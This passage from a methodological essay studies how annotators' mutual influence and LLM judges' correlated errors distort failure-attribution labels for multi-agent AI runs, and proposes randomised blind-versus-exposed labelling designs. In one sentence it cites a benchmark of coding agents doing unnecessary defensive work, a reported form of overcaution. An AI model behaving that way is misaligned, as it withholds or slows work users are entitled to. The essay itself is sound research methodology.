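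Ueda and colleagues instead give less weight to people who answer more often. This made the combined labels more robust to colluding workers who share their answers. The method suits an online crowd in which the colluders are also the busiest workers. It would not help Ada, Ben and Cora if each of them labels every failure, because their weights would be equal.

### When everyone finds the same failures hard

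Experts who never see each other's labels can still be wrong together if some failures are harder than others. Dendukuri and Joseph give a medical example in which two tests both work better on severely infected patients. The usual remedy is a random effect, a hidden quantity for each case that all annotators share. Applied to expert labels, their version would be

P(expert j is right about failure i) = Φ(aⱼ + bⱼuᵢ),

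where uᵢ is how easy failure i is, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The term aⱼ reflects the expert's skill, and bⱼ how strongly difficulty affects that expert. If bⱼ is 0 for everyone, the labels are conditionally independent again. A common alternative, which Erosheva and Joutard call a finite mixture, sorts cases into a few kinds instead of placing them on a continuous scale.

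How much shared difficulty matters depends on whether hard failures confuse experts or mislead them. Suppose half the failures are easy, with each expert right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 65% of the time. Average accuracy is still 80%, but three matching blind labels give odds of

(0.95³ + 0.65³) / (0.05³ + 0.35³) ≈ 26 to 1

instead of 64 to 1. Now suppose that experts are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the failures and only 20% of the time on the rest, because those failures look like something they aren't. Average accuracy is again 80%, but three matching labels give less than 7 to 1. Even the majority of a thousand blind experts would be right on only about 80% of failures, since it would get nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

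Copying does more harm when experts copy mainly on hard failures. In the example with easy and hard failures, suppose Ben and Cora copy Ada half the time. If they copy at random, a unanimous label has odds of about 8 to 1 of being correct. If they copy on every hard failure and no easy one, the odds are 4.3 to 1, barely better than for Ada's label alone. A model with one copying rate per expert can't represent this difference, so a team should at least let the rate differ between failures that experts marked as certain and those they marked as uncertain.

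### Finding copies through shared mistakes

Sometimes nobody recorded which experts saw each other's labels, so any influence may have to be inferred from the labels themselves. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed a way to detect copying between websites that publish the same kind of data. Two good sources will often agree because both are right, but there are many ways to be wrong, so sharing an unusual mistake suggests copying.

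Suppose Ada and Ben sort failures into nine categories, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the eight wrong categories. If they work independently, they give the same wrong label on 0.2 × 0.2 / 8 = 0.5% of failures. If Ben copies Ada's label half the time, they give the same wrong label on about 10%. One shared mistake multiplies the odds that Ben is copying by about 20. A shared correct label multiplies them by only 1.125, so it takes about 26 shared correct labels to raise the odds as much as one shared mistake. Each disagreement halves the odds.

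Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which appears to be built on the other, matched on 97%.

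Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying when the mistake is tempting, such as blaming a step with a dramatic error message. The team should therefore compare a pair of experts it suspects of copying with pairs it knows worked without seeing each other's labels. It also has to know which labels are wrong, and it needs to know when the experts entered them to tell who copied whom.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

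Language models on a panel make correlated errors because they learn from similar data in similar ways. Copying, in the sense above, is rarely the cause, since each model can label a trace without seeing the others' answers.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

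The random baseline is too low because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers attractive. Mistakes in the answer key may also explain part of the result for accurate models, which would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But neither problem seems likely to explain a gap this large.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how such correlation affects a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In two datasets, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the better explanation for a short story, and in the fourth, the better of two chatbot answers.

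| | Sentences (MNLI) | Sentences (SNLI) | Explanations | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges, out of nine | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote correct | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene correct | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge correct | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote, if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

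On the first dataset, the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem, as none of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from a single company. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

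For the first three datasets, the "correct" answer is the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors could be reasonable minority readings. Such readings can't explain all the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the chatbot dataset has fixed answers. Kohli also found that how much people disagreed about an item explained little of the lost accuracy. But models may find different items hard than people do, so a random effect estimated from the models' own answers might explain more.

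Kohli's judges include older models such as GPT-4o, but newer and stronger ones don't seem to avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined several language models by taking their median rating on seven sets of items. The median was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge, even with more capable models. The paper also examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a separate decision model, and the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Agreement that close is a reason to check whether the reference labels are right.

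The results matter for automatic failure attribution, which already uses panels of models. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) describes ECHO, which sends each failed run to three analysts with different roles, such as "conservative" or "skeptical", and weights their votes by stated confidence. It named the responsible agent in about 68% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 27% to 29%. The method assumes that the analysts are independent, but they all ran on one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving them different instructions may usefully direct them to different parts of a trace. But if the model misunderstands how a tool works, all three are likely to misunderstand it, and the method will add up their confidence as if they had reached their conclusions independently.

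### Ising models

If judges' errors are correlated, a model can estimate the correlations along with the judges' accuracy. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this for yes/no labels with a model that physicists developed for magnets. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j answers yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of answers when the true label is y is proportional to

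exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ reflects judge j's own tendency to answer yes, and Wⱼₖ how strongly judges j and k tend to answer yes together. Setting every W to 0 brings back conditional independence.

In the simpler version of the model, the pairwise terms W are the same whichever label is true. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, but its weights account for the dependence. The panel that copies Ada half the time fits this version, which is why a weighted vote could give the right odds there. In the fuller version, the terms depend on the true label, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence about which label is true. For example, models might all agree, rightly or wrongly, when a trace contains an error message and disagree when it doesn't. If one cause usually produces such a message, the amount of agreement is a clue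 to the cause.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind, a rule that assumes independence keeps making errors no matter how many judges are added, while the best rule's error falls to zero. They also tested the models with six language models as judges. When judging whether a passage answered a question, the fuller version was right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 80% for a plain majority. On toxic comments the figures were 79%, 72% and 69%, and on news summaries 68%, 61% and 60%.

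These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's conclusion that the judges are the bottleneck and better aggregation can't help much. But Kohli tested Dawid–Skene and two kinds of weighted vote, none of which uses patterns of agreement as evidence. One of the weighted votes did allow for correlation, but it beat the majority vote on chatbot answers and lost to it on explanations. The main comparison by Balasubramanian and colleagues, meanwhile, leaves out the best single judge, which Kohli's panels generally failed to beat. Running both tests on the same data would be useful.

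The fuller Ising model is hardly an option for a small panel of people. For six judges it has 43 unknowns, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 to 3,000 items. For three experts it has 13, but their labels provide only seven free frequencies, too few to determine all the unknowns.

### What the team has to know

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Likelihood with copying rates | The order of the labels, a record of who saw what, and some blind labels from each expert |
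| Less weight for agreeing exposed labels | The same record and an estimate of the copying rate |
| Random effect for difficulty | At least four annotators per failure, or good prior knowledge of their accuracy |
| Copy detection | Many failures labelled by the same pair, and knowledge of which labels are wrong |
| Ising model | Several annotators, few categories, and usually a thousand or more cases |

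Verified cases, whose causes the team has established without relying on the experts' labels, help with every method in the table. The team can use them to detect a prejudice that all the experts share, which Della Penna and Reid showed is impossible from labels alone.

The number of verified cases need not be large. The US National Institutes of Health describes a follow-up study in which Albert and Dodd assumed that researchers knew the true answer for a small percentage of cases. Estimates of the tests' errors then barely changed when the researchers assumed a different dependence structure.

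Unanimous labels are a good place to start checking. Suppose the museum team verifies the causes of 20 failures that Ada, Ben and Cora all blamed on the planner. If the true odds that each label is correct are 9 to 1, the team has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If Dawid–Skene's 1,300 to 1 were right, the chance would be under 2%. *JuryProbe* (2026) does something similar with panels of language models that check facts. When the judges accept a claim but seem likely to share a blind spot, the system checks the claim against evidence instead of trusting their agreement.

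The verified failures should resemble the ones the team wants to label. Planted errors are convenient, but if they are easier to spot than natural ones, the experts will look more accurate and less dependent than they are. The team can partly avoid this by drawing some cases at random from ordinary failures and rerunning the system with the suspected step corrected, although each rerun takes more resources than collecting another label.

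## Designing a labelling process that measures influence

A team has to plan for influence before labelling starts, because an expert who has seen a colleague's label can no longer give a blind one. The procedure below collects a blind label for every failure, shows a random selection of those labels to a second expert, and leaves discussion until the end.

### The first label

One expert reads each failure first, without seeing a label from any colleague or model. The expert names the component and the step, cites the evidence in the trace and says how confident they are. Ada, Ben and Cora take turns, so each goes first on a third of the failures.

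Some projects already use forms like this. *CUADebug* (2026) covers failures of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Two researchers separately recorded the step, the error category, the evidence, a correction and their confidence for each of 204 runs before discussing the run. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, the experts did not see each other's decisions or those of an automatic judge.

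The form should also let experts answer "cannot tell" when the trace does not show the cause. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a program that diagnoses security incidents. The program must cite recorded events for every claim, and it withholds its conclusion if a required event is missing. Experts who saw a colleague answer "cannot tell" could adopt that answer too, but in a blind round they do not see each other's answers.

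If reviewers can answer "unknown", the team has to define that answer carefully. In *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers judged which kinds of mistake occurred in 32 runs of software-repair agents. They gave the same answer about mistaken diagnosis in only two runs. Many of their disagreements about which kinds of mistake occurred were between "not observed" and "unknown".

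### Random exposure, then revision

After the first expert labels a failure, the software picks a second expert and decides at random whether to show them the first label. Random assignment makes the two groups of failures equally hard on average. If the team showed labels only for long traces, it could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the length. The software should also decide separately for each failure. Experts improve with practice, so if the team hid labels one month and showed them the next, it could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of practice.

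After both experts have submitted their answers, each sees the other's label and evidence and may revise their own answer in private. People sometimes change their minds on a second look regardless of what they are shown, so for a few failures the software should ask for a revision without showing anything new. Finally, the experts discuss the failures on which they still disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

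The software keeps every version. If it assigned the museum run to a blind second reading by Cora, the record might look like this:

| Time | Expert | Visible besides the trace | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:05 | Ada | Nothing | Planner, step 1 | 70% |
| Tuesday 14:20 | Cora | Nothing | Verifier, step 3 | 80% |
| Wednesday 09:10 | Ada | Cora's label and evidence | Planner, step 1 | 55% |
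| Wednesday 11:30 | Cora | Ada's label and evidence | Verifier, step 3 | 80% |
| Friday 15:00 | Ada, Ben and Cora | Everything above | Verifier, step 3 | Not asked |

The full record shows that Cora's written reasons lowered Ada's confidence but did not change her label, and that Ada changed it only in the meeting. A reader who had only the last row would see what looked like a unanimous verdict.

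### Estimating the copying rate

Suppose alpha is 0.40 for failures that both experts labelled blind and 0.70 for failures where the second expert saw the first label. Rearranging the earlier formula for the effect of copying gives

c = (alpha_exposed − alpha_blind) / (1 − alpha_blind) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5.

Chen and colleagues found better agreement, with blind alphas of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The same copying rate, c = 0.5, would raise these to 0.86 and 0.82, both above Krippendorff's stricter limit of 0.800.

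The estimate of c is rough in a project of ordinary size. Suppose a project has 300 failures with two equally common causes, and 90 of the failures get a blind second reading while 210 get an exposed one. If alpha is 0.40 for the blind readings and 0.70 for the exposed ones, the experts disagreed on 27 blind failures and about 32 exposed ones. The 95% confidence interval for c then runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the team would know that visible labels influence Ben, but not whether he follows them a quarter or two thirds of the time.

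The private revisions give a second measurement, the share of disagreements in which an expert adopts the colleague's label. This share will probably be lower than c, since an expert who has committed to an answer tends to defend it.

### Telling learning from copying

A rise in alpha does not prove that Ben copied Ada. After seeing her label, he may have reread a part of the trace he had skimmed and found that she was right. Agreement would then rise because Ben had checked the evidence, but the formula would still give a copying rate of 0.5.

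Suppose again that there are two equally common causes, that Ada is right 80% of the time, and that Ben is right 70% of the time when he can't see her labels. They then disagree on 38% of failures. Now suppose Ben can see Ada's labels. He might copy her label half the time. Or he might check it against the trace. In that case he never switches to a wrong label, and when hers is right and his would have been wrong, he switches to hers 79% of the time. Either way, they disagree on 19% of failures, so alpha is the same.

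| | Ben's accuracy when blind | With a correct label visible | With a wrong label visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies half the time | 70% | 85% | 35% |
| Adopts only correct labels | 70% | 94% | 70% |

The last column separates them, but the team can fill it in only for verified failures, which are either test runs with a planted error or natural failures checked by reruns. A planted wrong label should be one that a competent person might have written. For a natural failure, the wrong label should also name a step whose correction does not make the run succeed, since several steps may have contributed to the failure.

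Teams that label images already mix in cases with known answers. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a collection of aerial images with outlined shadows, pairs every batch of 100 images with five whose correct outlines the project has already decided, and rejects the batch if the annotator does too badly on those five. A team whose reviewers check existing failure labels could include five wrong labels in every hundred and count how many the reviewers catch.

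The experts should agree beforehand to being shown planted labels, and should know roughly how many of the visible labels are wrong. The team also has to remove the planted labels before it publishes anything.

### How many readings it takes

Suppose a certain kind of wrong label is tempting enough that experts choose it on 20% of failures even when they work blind. The team wants to know whether showing the label raises that to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

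n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 136 readings.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

This treats every reading as separate, but 20 readings by one person carry less information than one reading each by 20 people. If each expert works in only one of the two groups, the team has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of readings per expert and ρ is the correlation between two readings by the same expert. With 20 readings each and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 266 readings, which takes 14 experts, or 28 for the whole test.

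A panel of three can avoid most of this penalty if every expert works under both conditions. If Ben generally tends to blame planners, that tendency affects his blind and exposed readings alike and largely cancels in the comparison. Ada, Ben and Cora would each read 46 verified failures blind and 46 with a wrong label visible, which gives 138 readings per condition. If every visible label were wrong, the experts would soon learn to reject them all, so each expert also needs to read 46 failures with a correct label visible. That makes 414 readings in total, or about 166 hours at 24 minutes each.

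Few teams will spend that much time testing their own annotators, but a test that looks only for a large effect takes less. Detecting a rise from 20% to 50% takes 36 readings per group. With correct labels included, the three experts would do 108 readings in total, which would take about 43 hours.

Either version describes only Ada, Ben and Cora, and three people are too few to show how much experts in general differ in how readily they follow a label. The test may also understate how much experts influence each other in daily work, because half of its visible labels are wrong, and experts who know that will trust them less than a colleague's labels.

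### What expert time costs

The three experts who labelled MP-Bench for In and colleagues spent about 346 hours on 289 runs, Zhang and colleagues' experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs of Who&When, and Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 62.5 hours on 170 runs. Most of the difference comes from the number of readings. Every MP-Bench run was read three times, and each reading took about 24 minutes on average (about 31 for the longer runs and 14 for the shorter ones). Barke and colleagues report 20 to 24 minutes per run, and their total matches one reading of each run, so it seems to leave out the additional readings for their agreement test.

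The table estimates the labelling time for four plans, each covering 300 failures. It assumes that a blind reading takes 24 minutes and checking a visible label takes 14, roughly the ratio Deshpande and colleagues reported for TRAIL.

| Second reading | Expert-hours | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | Neither agreement nor influence |
| All exposed | 190 | Agreement with a visible label only |
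| 30% blind, 70% exposed | 205 | Blind alpha and, roughly, the copying rate |
| All blind | 240 | Blind alpha, more precisely |

Showing the second expert every first label saves 50 of the 240 hours. Hiding the first label for a random 30% of cases reduces that saving to 35 hours, but lets the team learn how far it can trust the other 70%. I would choose this plan for most projects that want to show labels.

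Labelling everything blind is better if the main purpose is to measure agreement or build a test set. Experts who can't see each other's labels can't copy them, though this means the copying rate can't be estimated. More blind pairs also narrow the confidence interval for an alpha of 0.40, from about 0.21–0.59 with 90 pairs to about 0.30–0.50 with 300.

Blind subsets are already common. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, a second annotator separately labelled 30% of the runs from three agents, and a third person settled the disagreements. The published agreement (a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88) is on whether a run succeeded, which is an easier question than where it went wrong.

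*LongRCA Bench* (2026) used 22 computer science students as annotators, and 294 of the 1,041 runs in its main round had more than one reading. Pairs of annotators named the same component 66.1% of the time and exactly the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the steps they named were more than 20 apart. If the second annotators had seen the first labels, the project might never have found out how hard the task was.

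### When an earlier label is worth showing

Long traces are the best reason to show annotators suggestions before they label. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), which studies search agents, average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (word fragments). A language model therefore proposed likely error regions and categories for each run before its one annotator read it. The annotators had to verify every proposal and could move or discard it. The project chose a model that it did not later test as a judge, so no judge could score well by matching its own suggestions.

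That precaution helps, but different models share many of their mistakes. Since every run had one annotator who had seen the proposals, nobody can work out from these labels what the annotators would have marked without seeing the proposals.

*LongRCA Bench* used a less laborious compromise for long histories. A model wrote factual summaries of what happened without judging the root cause, so annotators were not told whom to blame. Such a summary can still omit the event that matters.

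A second annotator does not solve the problem if both annotators see the same draft. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafted the labels for 1,794 runs of coding agents, and two people reviewed every failed run. Their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the label. Suppose two people have a blind alpha of 0.40, each accepts the draft unexamined 80% of the time, and the draft differs from a fresh human label as often as two people differ. They are sure to match whenever both accept it, so alpha becomes

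1 − (1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.78.

The reviewers may have been far more careful than this. The kappa cannot show it either way.

Accepting or rejecting a label is also a different task from producing one. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studies agents that look for faults in cloud services. Its reviewers judged 500 existing diagrams of how a fault had spread. Each reviewer accepted about 97%, and they agreed on 97.4% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.59. These figures measure how often two people object to the same diagram. In another task, two authors separately coded 154 failed runs and chose identical sets of codes for 93.5% of them. This is much better evidence that the categories work.

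Showing earlier labels is reasonable when the next expert can quickly check them against the trace, or when developers are about to inspect the component and would find a mistake anyway. The pathology panels in Kerr and colleagues' study were about as accurate with visible diagnoses as without. A team that only needs one good label per failure may accept the influence, as long as it does not later present the experts' agreement as independent.

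### Keeping adjudication from erasing the evidence

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to keep records of labels, although it covers a slightly different subject from failure causes, namely whether agents noticed a risk and acted safely. Three people labelled each item separately, without seeing the model judges' labels. Calibration reviewers then settled the unresolved cases and stored the final labels apart from the individual ones.

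Hiding the judges' labels makes the comparison between people and judges fair. Keeping the individual labels preserves a record of how much the labellers agreed (an alpha of 0.742). If the final labels had overwritten them, the file would show agreement on all 243 items.

The project started with 251 items and dropped eight, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because several labels were defensible. This gives the benchmark clearer answers, but it removes items on which experts could reasonably differ. The effect on raw agreement is small. If the annotators had split three ways on all eight, it would have been 74.6% instead of 77.1%.

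Wang and colleagues report what their second reviewer had seen before labelling, a detail most projects leave out. The reviewer labelled the 32 runs before seeing the primary labels, but had earlier seen summaries of the results and some calibration examples. The labels are still blind in the strict sense, but the two reviewers may have started from similar expectations.

Adjudicators then examined 110 differences between those reviewers and changed 17 of the primary labels. The primary labels may usually have been better, or the adjudicators may have treated them as the default. Hiding who wrote which label would rule out the second explanation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) did this when it combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between language models.

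Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, settled disagreements with a fixed rule. Annotators checked failed runs for 18 kinds of failure in two separate rounds, and a flag from anyone in either round counted. This keeps an observant annotator from being outvoted but produces more false alarms. Suppose a failure occurs in 50 of 1,000 runs, and two annotators each independently notice it 70% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the other runs. Accepting a flag from either annotator finds about 46 of the 50 failures but adds about 93 false alarms. Requiring both to flag the run finds about 25 and adds about two false alarms. Shi and colleagues asked for concrete evidence with each flag, which should keep false alarms below what this example suggests.

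Under their rule, one flag is enough to record a failure, so the final label stays the same if Ben repeats Ada's flag. But if he sees that Ada flagged nothing and stops looking, a failure she missed goes unrecorded. Blind rounds therefore matter most here for failures that the first annotator missed.

Before it sees any labels, the team should also decide which cases go to an adjudicator. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) shows how this choice can affect a classifier's score. The project first reviewed only the human labels that contradicted its automatic classifier, and the classifier scored 0.950. Such a review can only move labels towards the classifier. The project then used a rule fixed in advance, under which a third person reviewed every item where the classifier and two annotators did not all agree. This person did not see their labels, and the score fell to 0.900.

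A senior reviewer may need to see the earlier annotators' reasons, which exposes the final label to their influence. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a protocol for auditing medical AI, a senior physician sees three annotators' labels and reasons but not the model judge's. Senior physicians also review randomly selected cases, so that they don't see only the cases referred to them.

### Randomised visibility in practice

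None of the five studies (Shang et al., Wang et al., Shi et al., In et al. and Barke et al.) randomised whether an annotator could see an earlier label. Their data can show how well annotators agreed under each project's own rules, but not how much seeing an earlier label would have changed their answers.

In *Collab* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 90 people marked suspicious parts of deepfake videos over seven days, each using one of three versions of a tool. People identified deepfakes less accurately with a version that hid other people's labels than with the full tool. This is encouraging for visible labels, but viewers can often confirm a visual flaw once somebody points to it, and it is harder to confirm whether a planner should have avoided a blog.

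### What a dataset should publish

With the following material, an outsider could recalculate the agreement and judge how far the experts influenced each other:

- every individual label, including blind labels that an expert later changed, with a code for the annotator
- the time of each version and everything the annotator could see, including model suggestions, summaries and labels of similar cases
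- the confidence and evidence behind each label
- the instructions, the definition of the decisive step, and the date of any change to them
- the rule that assigned failures to blind or exposed readings, and the number of pairs in each group
- alpha for the blind labels, with its distance function and confidence interval, and a separate alpha for the exposed ones
- the adjudication rule, what the adjudicators saw, and how many labels they changed
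- the cases that the team dropped, with reasons
- the results on verified failures and planted labels, in a separate file
- any earlier contact the annotators had with the results or with each other's work.

A file of individual labels can also resolve inconsistencies in how a paper describes its labelling. The main text on Harbor-Index mentions 200 runs and two annotators, while its appendix describes 182 runs and two panels of three. Anyone with the individual labels could count the runs and annotators.

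Annotator codes give little privacy on a panel of three, because colleagues can easily guess who kept blaming the verifier. The published file would also show who deferred to whom. Before labelling starts, the team should tell the experts what it intends to publish and let them decline.
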